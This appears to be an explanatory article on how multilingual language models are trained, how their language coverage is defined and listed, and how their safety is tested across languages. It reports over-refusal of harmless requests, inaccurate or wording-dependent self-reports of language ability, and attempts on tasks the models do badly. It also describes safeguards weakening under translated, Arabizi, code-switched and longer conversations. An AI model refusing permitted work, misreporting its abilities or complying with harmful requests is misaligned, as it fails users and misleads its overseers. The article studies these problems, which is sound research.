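# Language coverage and safety evaluation in the development of multilingual language models

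## How a multilingual model is built and tested for safety

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing. A multilingual model learns from writing in several languages, so someone can ask a question in Hindi or Swahili and get an answer in the same language. Companies and research groups build these models in stages. They choose the text, build a tokenizer, carry out the main training run, and then train the model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. They often add a separate filter before testing and releasing the model. A language that is well covered at one stage may be missing from the next.

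### From raw text to a working assistant

Most of the training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit, keeps a public archive of web pages, and FineWeb2 is a cleaned collection from that archive with text in more than 1,000 languages. In a snapshot of Common Crawl's archive from early 2025, English made up 43.37% of the text, French 4.52%, Hindi 0.20%, and Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, 0.0009%, according to *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025).

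Developers can make the mix of languages in their training text more or less even than in the sources they draw on. *Beyond English* (2025) reports that English made up 92.64% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) puts English at only about 46% of Common Crawl, GPT-3's main source. The two figures come from different years and counting methods, but the gap is wide enough that the selection of text probably explains a good part of it. By contrast, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Swiss team trained its pair of openly documented models on 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the training text in languages other than English.

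Software has to identify the language of each text before anyone can compare languages, and it makes mistakes on messy web text. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) warn in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that their ranking of African languages depends heavily on the identification tool. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a benchmark for language identification, covers 109 languages, a small fraction of those in FineWeb2.

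The tokenizer cuts text into units called tokens, and the model works only with those units. Developers build it from a sample of text, giving frequent strings of characters their own tokens. A language that makes up little of the sample gets few tokens, so its words break into many short fragments. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) compares tokenizers on several European languages, using a tokenizer built only for each language as the baseline. Latvian text takes 2.10 times as many tokens as the baseline with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, and 1.72 times as many with that of Google's Gemma 3. For Italian, the figures are 1.38 and 1.16.

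Longer text costs more and takes longer to process. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft recipe for adding languages to existing models, counts this among the practical burdens on speakers of under-represented languages. Longer text may also reduce quality. Performance in Amharic was good for sorting texts by topic but dropped sharply for translation. Azime and colleagues suspect that the tokenization of Amharic's distinctive script explains the drop, but they did not test this.

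Developers choose the mix of languages and the tokenizer at the design stage, because the main training run requires both. In that run the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve the predictions slightly each time. Apertus processed 15 trillion tokens this way, on up to 4,096 processors. A language's influence on the model depends largely on its share of the training text and on how much the model's learning carries over from related languages. Few developers can afford to repeat such a run to add one language, so those who want to add one later usually continue training an existing model on new text, as Zamir and colleagues did for Chichewa and Māori.

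After its main training run, a model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions and has no particular tendency to decline dangerous ones. Instruction training teaches it to answer questions. According to Lai and colleagues, OpenAI did this for ChatGPT by having people write example answers for the model to imitate and having other people rank the model's own answers. A second model learned from those rankings to score answers, and its scores guided further training. Refusal training applies the same methods to harmful requests, with a polite refusal as the answer to imitate or the one ranked highest. Trainers also need harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how a historical poisoning was discovered. Without them, a model can learn to refuse harmless requests because of a few words, which is called over-refusal.

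Far fewer languages are covered at this stage. The Apertus team had material in 149 languages, against 1,811 in the main run. Zamir and colleagues found that most low-resource languages lack enough instruction examples, and filled the gap by translating examples from other languages. Refusal examples are even harder to obtain. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives three reasons: native speakers willing to work on such sensitive material are slow and costly to recruit, machine translation misses locally specific harms, and language models often decline to translate harmful text. Developers therefore rely on refusal training in English, but how much of it carries over to other languages varies considerably.

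Many developers then add a guard model, a separate model that screens incoming requests, outgoing answers or both for harmful content. Developers can retrain or replace it without touching the main model, which makes it an attractive way to correct behaviour in some languages after the main training run. But a guard model learns from its own data, so its language coverage may not match the main model's. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes content filtering as still centred mainly on English, even where newer tokenizers handle other languages better.

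### Safety tests and release

"Safety" has several meanings in this literature. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) distinguishes three: whether a system produces or catches hateful, sexual, extremist or similar content; whether someone can get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse; and whether a model using tools can be drawn into fraud or leaking private data. Multilingual testing has mostly dealt with the first two.

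In the basic safety test, testers give the model a fixed set of harmful requests, a grader (a person or, more often now, another language model) marks each answer, and the score is the share answered safely. Many researchers instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe, compliant answer. Testers also need a set of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. The share of harmless requests refused is the over-refusal rate.

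Neuwinger and colleagues ran both halves in many languages at once. They began with 200 harmful requests in English, produced versions in 60 languages, and matched them with harmless requests of nearly the same wording. Three of the openly available models they tested came out quite differently:

- Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to none of the English originals and to 13.7% of the translated versions.
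- OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 0.4% on the translated versions, but it refused 31.8% of the harmless requests.
- Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, did worse on the English originals (13.0%) than on the translated versions (5.3%).

Olmo's result fits the pattern most people expect, but Llama's shows that the pattern doesn't always hold. Some of the responses counted as over-refusals were arguably reasonable. When safety experts who spoke the languages checked a sample, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. This casts more doubt on the 31.8% as an absolute level than on the comparison between models, since every model received the same requests.

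A fixed list finds only the failures that its writers thought of. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to provoke bad answers and adjust their approach to the model's responses. Language models can do some of this work, and *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers both human and automated red-teaming. It reports that models become much more vulnerable as a conversation gets longer, and that English tests with a single request substantially underestimate the problem. Neuwinger and colleagues rate human red-teaming highest in quality, but add that it is rarely done at scale in low-resource languages.

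At release, the developer publishes the model or opens access to it, usually with a system card that reports the tests and safeguards. The developer also names the supported languages, those it means people to use. Training a model in a language, supporting that language and testing the model in it are separate things. The Apertus team trained on 1,811 languages and tested on benchmarks covering 94, and those benchmarks measured cultural knowledge, general knowledge and instruction-following, not safety. In their release notice, the team tell users that the models may still produce toxic output and need additional testing before deployment. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap among 24 top-ranked models that came with a system report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but the developers of only five reported safety training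 and red-teaming in several languages.

### Resource levels, and the case of Swahili

Researchers sort languages by "resource level", roughly how much material exists to train and test a model on. High-resource languages have plenty of digital text and labelled data (text that people have annotated, for example by marking abusive comments), while low-resource languages have little of either. These terms are common in work on multilingual safety, but their meaning varies. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers that mention the keyword, found limited consensus on what qualifies as low-resource.

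The best-known scheme comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted languages into six classes by the amount of unlabelled text, measured by the number of Wikipedia pages, and of labelled data, measured by the number of entries in two large catalogues of language datasets. They counted each dataset as one unit whatever its size, since they reasoned that different tasks need very different amounts of data. Class 0, "The Left-Behinds", had 2,191 languages, about 88% of the total, with practically no resources. Class 5, "The Winners", had seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Classes 1 to 4 had 222, 19, 28 and 18 languages, according to the counts reproduced in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022).

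Wikipedia was a sensible stand-in for training text in 2020. It is a poorer one now that developers train on the web at large, and *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) makes the case for using the size of Common Crawl data instead. Zamir and colleagues also consider the six classes out of date, and count words in FineWeb2:

- extreme-low: up to 5 million words
- low: up to 2 billion
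- mid: up to 100 billion
- high: anything above that

They call these boundaries indicative.

Safety researchers more often classify languages by their share of Common Crawl. Lai and colleagues called a language high-resource above 1% of the archive, medium between 0.1% and 1%, low between 0.01% and 0.1%, and extremely low below that. Later safety work tends to merge the bottom two categories, so languages under 0.1% are commonly called low-resource.

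This convention classifies languages by their amount of text, regardless of how many people speak them. In Lai and colleagues' table, Swahili has 71 million speakers and 0.0077% of the archive, while Bulgarian has 8 million speakers and 0.29%, nearly 38 times as much text. Languages near a boundary can also be classified inconsistently. Bengali's share was 0.093% in 2023, just under the cutoff, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) lists it as both medium-resource and low-resource in the same appendix.

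Swahili is nowhere near the line, and researchers still disagree about it, because they are counting different things.

| Classification | What it rests on | Where Swahili falls |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Wikipedia pages and catalogued datasets | class 2 of 0 to 5 |
| Lai and colleagues | share of Common Crawl, four levels | extremely low |
| *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* | share of Common Crawl, three levels | low |
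| Onuoha and colleagues | number and variety of available datasets | mid |
| Azime and colleagues | web text, translation scores, speakers, national AI policy | "fully ready" for safety benchmarks |

Azime and colleagues compare African languages with one another, and Swahili has the most text of the 14 languages in their test suite. By this comparison Hausa is mid-resource, although Onuoha and colleagues use it as their example of a low-resource language.

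The right count depends on the question. For predicting how well a model will handle Swahili, it is probably the amount of text. Azime and colleagues compared the amount of text each language has in FineWeb2 with how well OpenAI's GPT-4o performs in that language relative to English. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation (1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly). They advise caution because they compared only 14 languages.

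Datasets suitable for training or testing a model for safety are easier to find in Swahili than the language's share of the web suggests. Onuoha and colleagues kept Swahili's "mid" label for that reason, while acknowledging that the 0.1% rule would put it in the same tier as Hausa. They then audited safety datasets, assessing the part of each dataset in each language separately. Swahili fell between Hausa and French on most of the shortcomings they looked for, which they take as some evidence for the "mid" label on the things they measured.

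## What it means to cover a language

A statement such as "this model covers Swahili" can mean several different things:

- The developer used Swahili text in the main training run.
- The model can understand and write Swahili.
- The developer lists Swahili as a supported language.
- The developer included Swahili examples in refusal training.
- The developer tested the model's safety in Swahili.
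- Someone outside the company tested the model's safety in Swahili.

Nobody directly decides on a model's ability in a language. A model trained on a huge sweep of the web usually picks up languages that its developer never set out to teach, which *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) calls "incidental multilingualism". The other items are deliberate choices, and making one doesn't commit anyone to the next.

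### Llama 3 and Apertus, step by step

Meta's Llama 3 models date from 2024, so their figures are out of date, but Meta and others documented them well. Meta planned for non-English languages when it designed the tokenizer, adding 28,000 tokens to support them for a total vocabulary of 128,000, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical report. The extra tokens improved the model's results without changing how the tokenizer splits English. About 8% of the training text was multilingual, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), a comparison of what models know about nine countries. Non-English languages made up about 2% of Llama 2's training text.

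After the main training run, Meta concentrated on eight languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. It listed them as supported and tuned the model for safety in them. Yong and colleagues note that Meta's red-teaming results also cover eight languages, six of them high-resource. Meta's training, support, refusal training and own tests all cover this small group.

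In the model card for Llama 3.1, Meta states that it trained the model on more languages than the eight it supports, but it puts use in any unlisted language out of scope. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in seven languages and found that the models could converse in Arabic and Japanese, which Meta didn't support. The seven left out Italian, Portuguese and Thai, which Meta did support. Neuwinger and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 in 60 languages. Outside testers choose languages for their own reasons, so their lists may not match the developer's.

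Other developers also adapted Llama 3 to new languages. Yong and colleagues point to its adaptation for Indonesian, which is missing from Meta's safety results. The project they cite, MERaLiON-TextLLM, also covers Chinese, Malay and Singlish, none of which has its own entry on Meta's list.

Hindi is the only language studied in *Do You Know About My Nation?* that seems to be absent from Llama 2's training text. Yet researchers tested the model's safety in Hindi, and Yong and colleagues reproduce the result, a harmlessness score of 63.5 in Hindi compared with 85.4 in English. Outside researchers can therefore test a model's safety in a language that makes up little or none of its training text.

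The Swiss project Apertus has published a language count for nearly every step of development. Swiss AI claims "1811 natively supported languages" in its description of the smaller model, *Apertus 8B Instruct 2509*. The training text contains the same number of languages, so "supported" seems to mean only that the training text included some of that language. Instruction training covered only 149 languages, so at least 1,662 of the "supported" ones had no examples of how to answer a question or decline a harmful one.

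The safety tests cover even fewer languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran one multilingual safety benchmark, LinguaSafe, in 12 languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Czech, English, Hungarian, Korean, Malay, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. None of Switzerland's four national languages is among them, although the team had written training examples for Romansh, the smallest of the four, and measured how well the model translates it. They acknowledge that their safety testing doesn't cover all the languages they trained on.

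Results were fairly even across the 12 languages. On requests about crime, where a lower score is better, the larger Apertus model scored 39.1 in English, and its scores ranged from 38.1 in Vietnamese to 44.0 in Korean. This is mildly reassuring for languages with a fair amount of text, but it is weak evidence about the other 1,800 or so, most of which have far less.

### What developers' lists promise

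Developers publish their language lists in different places and make different promises about the languages on them. The table compares the main lists, using documentation from Meta, Google, Anthropic and Swiss AI.

| Product | Languages | What the developer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3 (text) | 8 | official support |
| Llama 4 (text) | 12 | official support |
| Gemini models | 109 | the model understands the language and, if it produces text, can respond in it |
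| "Help me write" in Gmail | 8 | Gemini can draft emails |
| Gemma 3 | over 140 | "multilingual support" |
| Claude, menus and settings | 11 entries | the interface is available in the language |
| Claude, published test scores | 15 | ability relative to English |
| Apertus 8B | 1,811 | "natively supported" |

Mukherjee and colleagues overstate when they write that no major provider publishes an official list. As the table shows, Google names all 109 languages for its Gemini models, which now include Gemini 4 Argon, its newest. Meta gives its counts in an answer to developers who want to adapt Llama to other languages, which its licence allows.

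In the Gemini list, Google promises that the model can understand and answer in certain languages, but gives no information on refusal training or safety tests. A Hausa speaker who finds Hausa there can't tell from the list how the model handles a dangerous request. The list also doesn't show which languages a particular product supports. For eligible subscribers, Google offers the email-drafting feature in only eight languages, while the Gemini side panel in the same Gmail window works in many more, including Arabic and Catalan.

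Anthropic takes a looser approach. Its *Multilingual support* gives scores for 15 languages on a multiple-choice knowledge test, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. It adds that Claude is capable in many others and that customers should test the languages they need. The scores also differ between models, so a company can't easily make one claim about all its models. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists 11 entries, but these are for menus and buttons, and the page tells users that they can chat in any language whatever the setting. Taking that list as the model's language coverage would badly underestimate what it can do.

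### Asking the model which languages it speaks

Many users will ask a model which languages it supports. Mukherjee and colleagues tested how reliable the answers are, using one recent model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. They asked each model to list its supported languages, wording the request 20 different ways in English. They then had it write a sentence in every language it listed and used language-identification software to check whether each sentence was in the right language.

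The answers depended heavily on the wording. Llama 4 Maverick claimed between 1 and 183 languages. The software confirmed 134 of its claims across all wordings combined, but English was the only language confirmed every time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each claimed 187 in total. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite claimed only 18, about a sixth of the number on Google's current list.

A model has no record of its own training, so it produces a plausible list of languages, which changes with the question. The test of the claims was also lenient, because a sentence can be recognisable as Wolof and still be poorly written.

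To test how useful models are in practice, Mukherjee and colleagues gave them tasks involving stories, translation and programming in 203 languages, and told them they could decline any task they couldn't do reliably. On most tasks the models still attempted more than 94% of requests, and often more than 98%, though far fewer of the results were correct. Models therefore rarely refuse tasks they do badly, and a user who doesn't read the language well may not notice the errors. Some of the errors may come from the non-English prompts, which the team produced by machine translation. Translation software is weakest in the languages where the models did worst.

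Models are also commonly found to understand a language better than they write it. GPT-5.4, the best model at translation, scored 45.5 when translating into English and 35.4 when translating out of it, on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. The gap fits this finding, though scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable. The difference between understanding and writing matters for safety because a model may understand a harmful request in a language but be unable to phrase a clear refusal or direct the user to help in that language.

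### Dialects, scripts and mixed languages

The definition of coverage starts to fail because the lists treat a language as a single thing with a name, which it isn't for many speakers.

Google's list, for example, has one entry for Kurdish. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) compares how translation systems handle its two main varieties, Kurmanji and Sorani. Aya-101, an open model for 101 languages, treats them as one language. NLLB, Meta's translation model, gives each its own code, which also specifies the script, Latin for Kurmanji and Arabic for Sorani. A developer could train and test only on Kurmanji and still list "Kurdish", leaving Sorani speakers with a model nobody had checked in their variety.

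Llama 3.2's list doesn't distinguish between varieties either, so it is unclear whether its entry for English includes Singlish, the English-based speech of Singapore. The MERaLiON-TextLLM team evidently thought Singlish needed separate work.

When researchers measure varieties separately, the differences can be large. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a preliminary benchmark to test translation between German and six varieties of Romansh. For translation into German, the better of the two Apertus models scored between 27.9 and 44.7 depending on the variety, a range that a single figure for Romansh would have hidden. Counting dialects separately can also change which languages look well resourced. Azime and colleagues found that Egyptian Arabic has far more Wikipedia articles than any other African language they counted, and that Moroccan Arabic leads in FineWeb2. A list with a single entry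 for Arabic would not show either dialect.

Script raises a similar problem. Many Arabic speakers type Arabic online in Latin letters, a practice known as Arabizi. Anthropic advises customers to submit text in its native script for the best results, which is sensible for a company preparing documents but of little use to people who type in Arabizi on their phones. Script can affect safety as well as quality. Yong and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models that stayed safe in standard Arabic script gave unsafe answers to Arabizi. Those models are now old, but a safety result for Arabic in one script still doesn't establish safety in another. Google's list specifies the script for only two entries, Chinese and Meiteilon.

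Code-switching is even harder to cover, because lists of languages don't include mixtures. Someone in Delhi may write half a message in Hindi and half in English. Google and Meta both list Hindi and English, but testing a model in each language separately doesn't show how it handles the mixture. Yong and colleagues report that mixed messages have weakened models' safeguards in several studies, and that most safety tests still use one language at a time. Listing every mixture wouldn't work either, because 109 languages make 5,886 possible pairs, and hardly anyone mixes most of them. A developer would have to find out which mixtures its users write and test those.

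Catalan presents the opposite difficulty, because a model could use it before its developer promised to support it. According to *Digits and junk*, an article in the Catalan newspaper *Ara*, Gemini had long understood Catalan because its training text included so much of the web, but Google offered no guarantee of service. Google formally added support for about thirty languages, including Catalan, with Gemini 3 Pro, though the model's ability in Catalan may have changed little. The article also claims that Meta's assistant in WhatsApp knows Catalan perfectly well, but Meta doesn't support the language, and the assistant tells Catalan speakers that it doesn't speak it.

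These cases suggest that a claim of coverage such as "supports Arabic" should also name the variety and the script, and make clear whether it concerns training, support or testing.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

The hardest question concerns languages like Japanese in Llama 3, which the model can use but the developer neither lists as supported nor tests for safety. Meta addressed these languages with a disclaimer that named the eight it had worked on and placed the rest out of scope.

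Developers have good reason to list only the languages they have tested. They can vouch only for those, and a clear list tells anyone adapting the model which other languages they will have to test themselves. Testing every language looks impossible. The Apertus team made languages a central aim of their project and still tested only 12 out of 1,811. Requiring developers to test every language a model can use might also backfire, since the easiest way to comply would be to remove small languages from the training text.

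Yong and colleagues argue that exempting languages from safety tests is hard to justify. Web text that is nominally in English contains stray passages in other languages, which helps models carry abilities across languages. Exempting a language therefore doesn't stop a model from using it. The model just goes untested in that language, and safeguards are often weakest in the exempted languages. They also want disclaimers that tell speakers when a developer has done no safety training in their language, but they regard these as a minimum, to go with wider testing.

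A disclaimer can shift responsibility between developers, but it does little for the people who use the finished product. The MERaLiON-TextLLM team could read Meta's model card and plan their own tests. Someone typing Japanese into an app that another company built on Llama will probably never see the card, and the model is unlikely to warn them, since the models in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment seldom declined a task.

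An unlisted language isn't necessarily unsafe, as defenders of disclaimers can point out. Llama 3.3's results support this to some extent, since it did better on Neuwinger and colleagues' translated requests than on the English originals, and most of the translations were into unlisted languages. But an average over 60 languages can hide very bad results in a few of them, and this evidence exists only because outsiders tested languages that Meta had left out.

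Nobody can test everything, but this is a much weaker reason to skip a language if the model demonstrably speaks it and many people are likely to use it. Arabic and Japanese plainly met both conditions for Llama 3. A short conversation in each would have shown that the model could speak them.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose another approach: developers should publish a list of supported languages for each version of a model, and the model should decline requests in other languages. Users would then see the limit when they use the model, not only in a disclaimer. But the model would also turn away many more people whom it understands, as has happened to Catalan speakers on WhatsApp. The restriction would work only where the developer controls the product, because anyone who downloads an open model can train it away. Even in a hosted product, the filter would first have to identify the language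 of each message, which is least certain for dialects, Arabizi and mixed-language messages.

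## What a safety target says about each language

A safety target is the level of safe behaviour a developer requires before releasing a model. A model tested in several languages usually scores differently in each, so the target also needs a rule for handling those differences. Two developers could both require "80% safe" and reach opposite decisions about the same model because one averages the scores across languages and the other uses the lowest score.

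### Five possible targets

In the formulas below, $s_l$ is the model's safety score in language $l$, from 0 to 100, $n$ is the number of languages tested, and $T$ is a pass mark that the developer chooses.

The simplest target is a minimum average, with every language counting equally:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l} s_l \ge T$$

A target for the average score rules out widespread failure but permits a severe failure in one language if scores in the others are high enough. A model that scores 90 in 19 languages and 18 in a twentieth has an average of 86.4. Testing the model in more languages where it does well would raise the average without making it safer for speakers of the twentieth.

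A developer might prefer to give more weight to languages with more speakers. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a weighting for measuring how well tools such as machine translation serve the world, and it works equally well for safety scores:

$$\sum_{l} w_l\, s_l \ge T, \qquad w_l = \frac{p_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{k} p_k^{\tau}}$$

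Here $p_l$ is the number of people who speak the language, and $\tau$ (tau) is a number from 0 to 1. Every speaker counts equally when tau is 1, and every language counts equally when it is 0, which gives the plain average again. By the counts given earlier, Swahili has 71 million speakers and Bulgarian has 8 million, so Swahili gets nearly nine times Bulgarian's weight when tau is 1 and about three times when it is 0.5.

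The choice of tau strongly affects how languages rank. Blasi and colleagues worked out which languages would benefit the world most if their technology improved. Counting by speakers put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish near the top, intermediate values of tau favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and values closer to 0 favoured very small ones such as North Sami. A safety target weighted by speakers can therefore be met despite bad results in small languages. Weighting by a product's users has the same effect and can be circular, because people avoid a product that works badly in their language, which then lowers that language's weight.

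A worst-language target drops the weights and requires every language to pass:

$$\min_{l} s_l \ge T$$

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, follow the philosopher John Rawls in recommending the model whose lowest score across languages is highest. They were writing about accuracy on language tasks, but part of their argument also applies to safety. A weighted average of the languages' scores can never fall below the lowest score, so a high minimum protects a developer who is unsure which weights are right. They show that, under certain assumptions about the available models, the model with the highest minimum is also the best choice under the least favourable weights.

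A target for a model's lowest score across languages has a drawback, because that score depends partly on chance. Suppose a model's true rate of safe responses is 95% in each of 60 languages, and testers use 200 requests per language. Its lowest score will probably be about 91% by chance alone. Each extra language gives the model another chance to miss the target, so the target also gives developers a reason to test fewer languages.

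A gap target limits how far any language may fall behind English:

$$\max_{l}\,(s_{\text{English}} - s_l) \le D$$

$D$ is the largest difference allowed. Setting it to zero would require the model to do at least as well in every language as in English. *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations* (2021), a study of models that match images to text, defines equal accuracy across languages and says it is impossible to achieve for all of them in practice. Choudhury and Deshpande consider equal accuracy a worthwhile long-term goal but warn that developers who insist on it when choosing between models may pick one that is worse overall.

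A gap target limits how much less safe a model can be in other languages than in English, but a model that is equally unsafe in every language still meets it. Llama 3.3 would easily meet it on its average over the translated requests, because it gave more unsafe answers in English than in translation. A developer can also narrow the gap by letting the English score fall.

Finally, a developer can set a separate baseline $b_l$ for each language:

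$$s_l \ge b_l \quad \text{for every language } l$$

Yong and colleagues suggest that researchers explore baselines suited to each language's cultural context and users, alongside a basic threshold that applies to every language. If a developer sets the same baseline for every language, the result is a worst-language target. If it sets each baseline at the model's current score, the target only requires that the model not get worse in any language.

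### The same scores under each target

Yong and colleagues show the problem with averages using harmlessness scores from a 2024 paper. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and developers have long since replaced them, so the scores only illustrate the arithmetic. Higher scores are better. The last row is calculated from these scores.

| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM-2 | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
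| English | 99.0 | 89.7 | 85.4 | 94.0 |
| Chinese | 91.9 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 89.4 |
| French | 86.3 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 90.6 |
| Russian | 87.5 | 85.9 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| German | 85.3 | 83.6 | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| Arabic | 90.8 | 82.6 | not tested | 43.4 |
| Hindi | 81.7 | 83.0 | 63.5 | 36.8 |
| Spanish | 91.5 | 85.7 | 79.3 | 88.8 |
| Japanese | 79.0 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 60.2 |
| Bengali | 62.6 | 78.1 | not tested | 18.4 |
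| Average | 85.56 | 82.17 | 77.53 | 69.32 |
| Worst language | 62.6 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 18.4 |
| Largest gap from English | 36.4 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 75.6 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT ranks first on the plain average. Google's PaLM-2 ranks first on the worst-language target because its lowest score, in Japanese, is 7.5 points above ChatGPT's lowest, in Bengali. PaLM-2 also ranks first on the gap target, partly because its English score is lower. If ChatGPT had scored 82 in English instead of 99, its largest gap would have been 19.4 points and it would have ranked first on the gap target without being safer in any language.

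ChatGPT usually has the better weighted average, because PaLM-2 does better only in Hindi and Bengali. If the other nine languages counted equally, Bengali would need more than 26% of the total weight for PaLM-2 to have the better average. Bengali speakers make up far less than that share of the speakers of these ten languages. But for a company that sold a product only to English and Bengali speakers, PaLM-2 would be the better choice if Bengali speakers made up more than three-eighths of its users.

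Setting a baseline for each language can favour either model. Only PaLM-2 passes if the baseline is 70 in every language, but only ChatGPT passes if it is 60 in Bengali and 75 in the other languages.

None of these targets would lead a developer to choose Vicuna, an open model from 2023. Yong and colleagues call its average high, although it is the lowest of the four. Their warning still applies when the target is a minimum average, because a developer that required only an average of 65 would have released Vicuna despite its score of 18.4 in Bengali.

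The choice of languages matters at least as much as the formula. On English, French and German alone, Vicuna has both the best average (91.0) and the best worst-language score (88.3) of the four models. Without Arabic and Bengali, the two languages in which Llama-2 has no score, ChatGPT's lowest score rises to 79.0, and it beats PaLM-2 on the worst-language target too. A target therefore has to name its languages, or a developer can meet it by leaving out those in which its model scores poorly.

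### A separate limit on refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would meet all five targets, so a developer also needs a limit on over-refusal. If $r_l$ is the over-refusal rate in language $l$, the simplest limit is $r_l \le R$ for every language, where $R$ is the highest rate the developer will accept.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested two versions of the smaller Apertus model, from Switzerland, on the same translated requests. Unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 10.1% in the earlier version to 1.9% in version 1.5, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. A developer looking only at the safety score would see a clear improvement and miss that the model now refuses about one harmless request in four. Avoiding unsafe answers doesn't always require refusing so many harmless requests. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the harmful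 requests and refused 3.5% of the harmless ones, although it refused 17.0% of a second harmless set.

The limit on over-refusal should be above zero. Human reviewers disputed many of the "harmless" labels in these tests, and Neuwinger and colleagues found a similar problem in OR-Bench, an established over-refusal test. Their model judge classified about 20% of OR-Bench's requests as harmful, so a good model should refuse some of them. The researchers also set aside requests that a model should answer only in part, without the dangerous details, and counted over-refusal only on requests that are safe to answer in full.

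Measuring refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests also helps explain a bad safety score. A model may comply with harmful requests in a low-resource language because its safety training doesn't work in that language, or because it follows all instructions poorly there. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured both rates in 23 languages for this reason. The refusal rate for harmless requests averaged 9.8% in the low-resource languages, much lower than the rate for harmful ones.

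### Three tiers of testing

No developer can test every language to the same depth, so one proposal is to set different requirements for different groups of languages. It appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers. The brief deals only with the most severe risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) and serious cyberattacks. It suggests three tiers:

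- full coverage for high-priority languages, which developers would choose by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources
- basic coverage for additional languages
- a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, together with targeted research

The tiers seem to describe how thoroughly developers test, though the brief is loosely worded. It doesn't specify how many languages belong in each tier or what score sets the floor. The floor resembles a worst-language target, but a developer can enforce it only in the languages it tests, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages.

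For adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers, the brief calls for broader coverage than the tiers would give. Testing the most widely spoken languages first protects most ordinary users, who write in the languages they speak, but an attacker can use any language, including one with hardly any users on the product. Weighting by speakers or users therefore makes sense for accidental harm but very little for deliberate misuse, where the weakest language matters most.

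As the brief notes, any target also has to specify whether it applies to the model or to the finished product. Researchers don't yet know whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the filters around it, or both, so the Frontier Model Forum wants developers to test them separately. A product could meet its target because of a good filter while the model underneath fails, which matters if the developer also offers the model without the filter.

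Refusal rates treat all unsafe answers alike. For weapons and cyberattacks, the brief favors measuring how much an answer helps someone beyond what they could have found without the model. By this measure, the same answer could be more dangerous in one language than in another, because useful information may be easy to find online in one and scarce in the other. The brief therefore calls for a separate baseline in each language.

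### Harms that people recognise everywhere, and harms they don't

Applying one pass mark to every language works best when people agree on what is harmful, and often they do. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful requests and label each one as a global or a local harm. People across the world recognise a global harm, such as a request for help with suicide, while recognising a local harm takes knowledge of a particular culture or history. Their example of a local harm is a question in Filipino asking why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group in the Philippines whom the education system has left out, and a model without this context might treat the question as a neutral one about schooling.

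The writers produced 7,419 requests and labelled 66% of them global and 34% local. The local share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino and was 42% in English, so local harms are a concern for large languages too. The writers chose what to write, so these shares don't measure how often real users make such requests.

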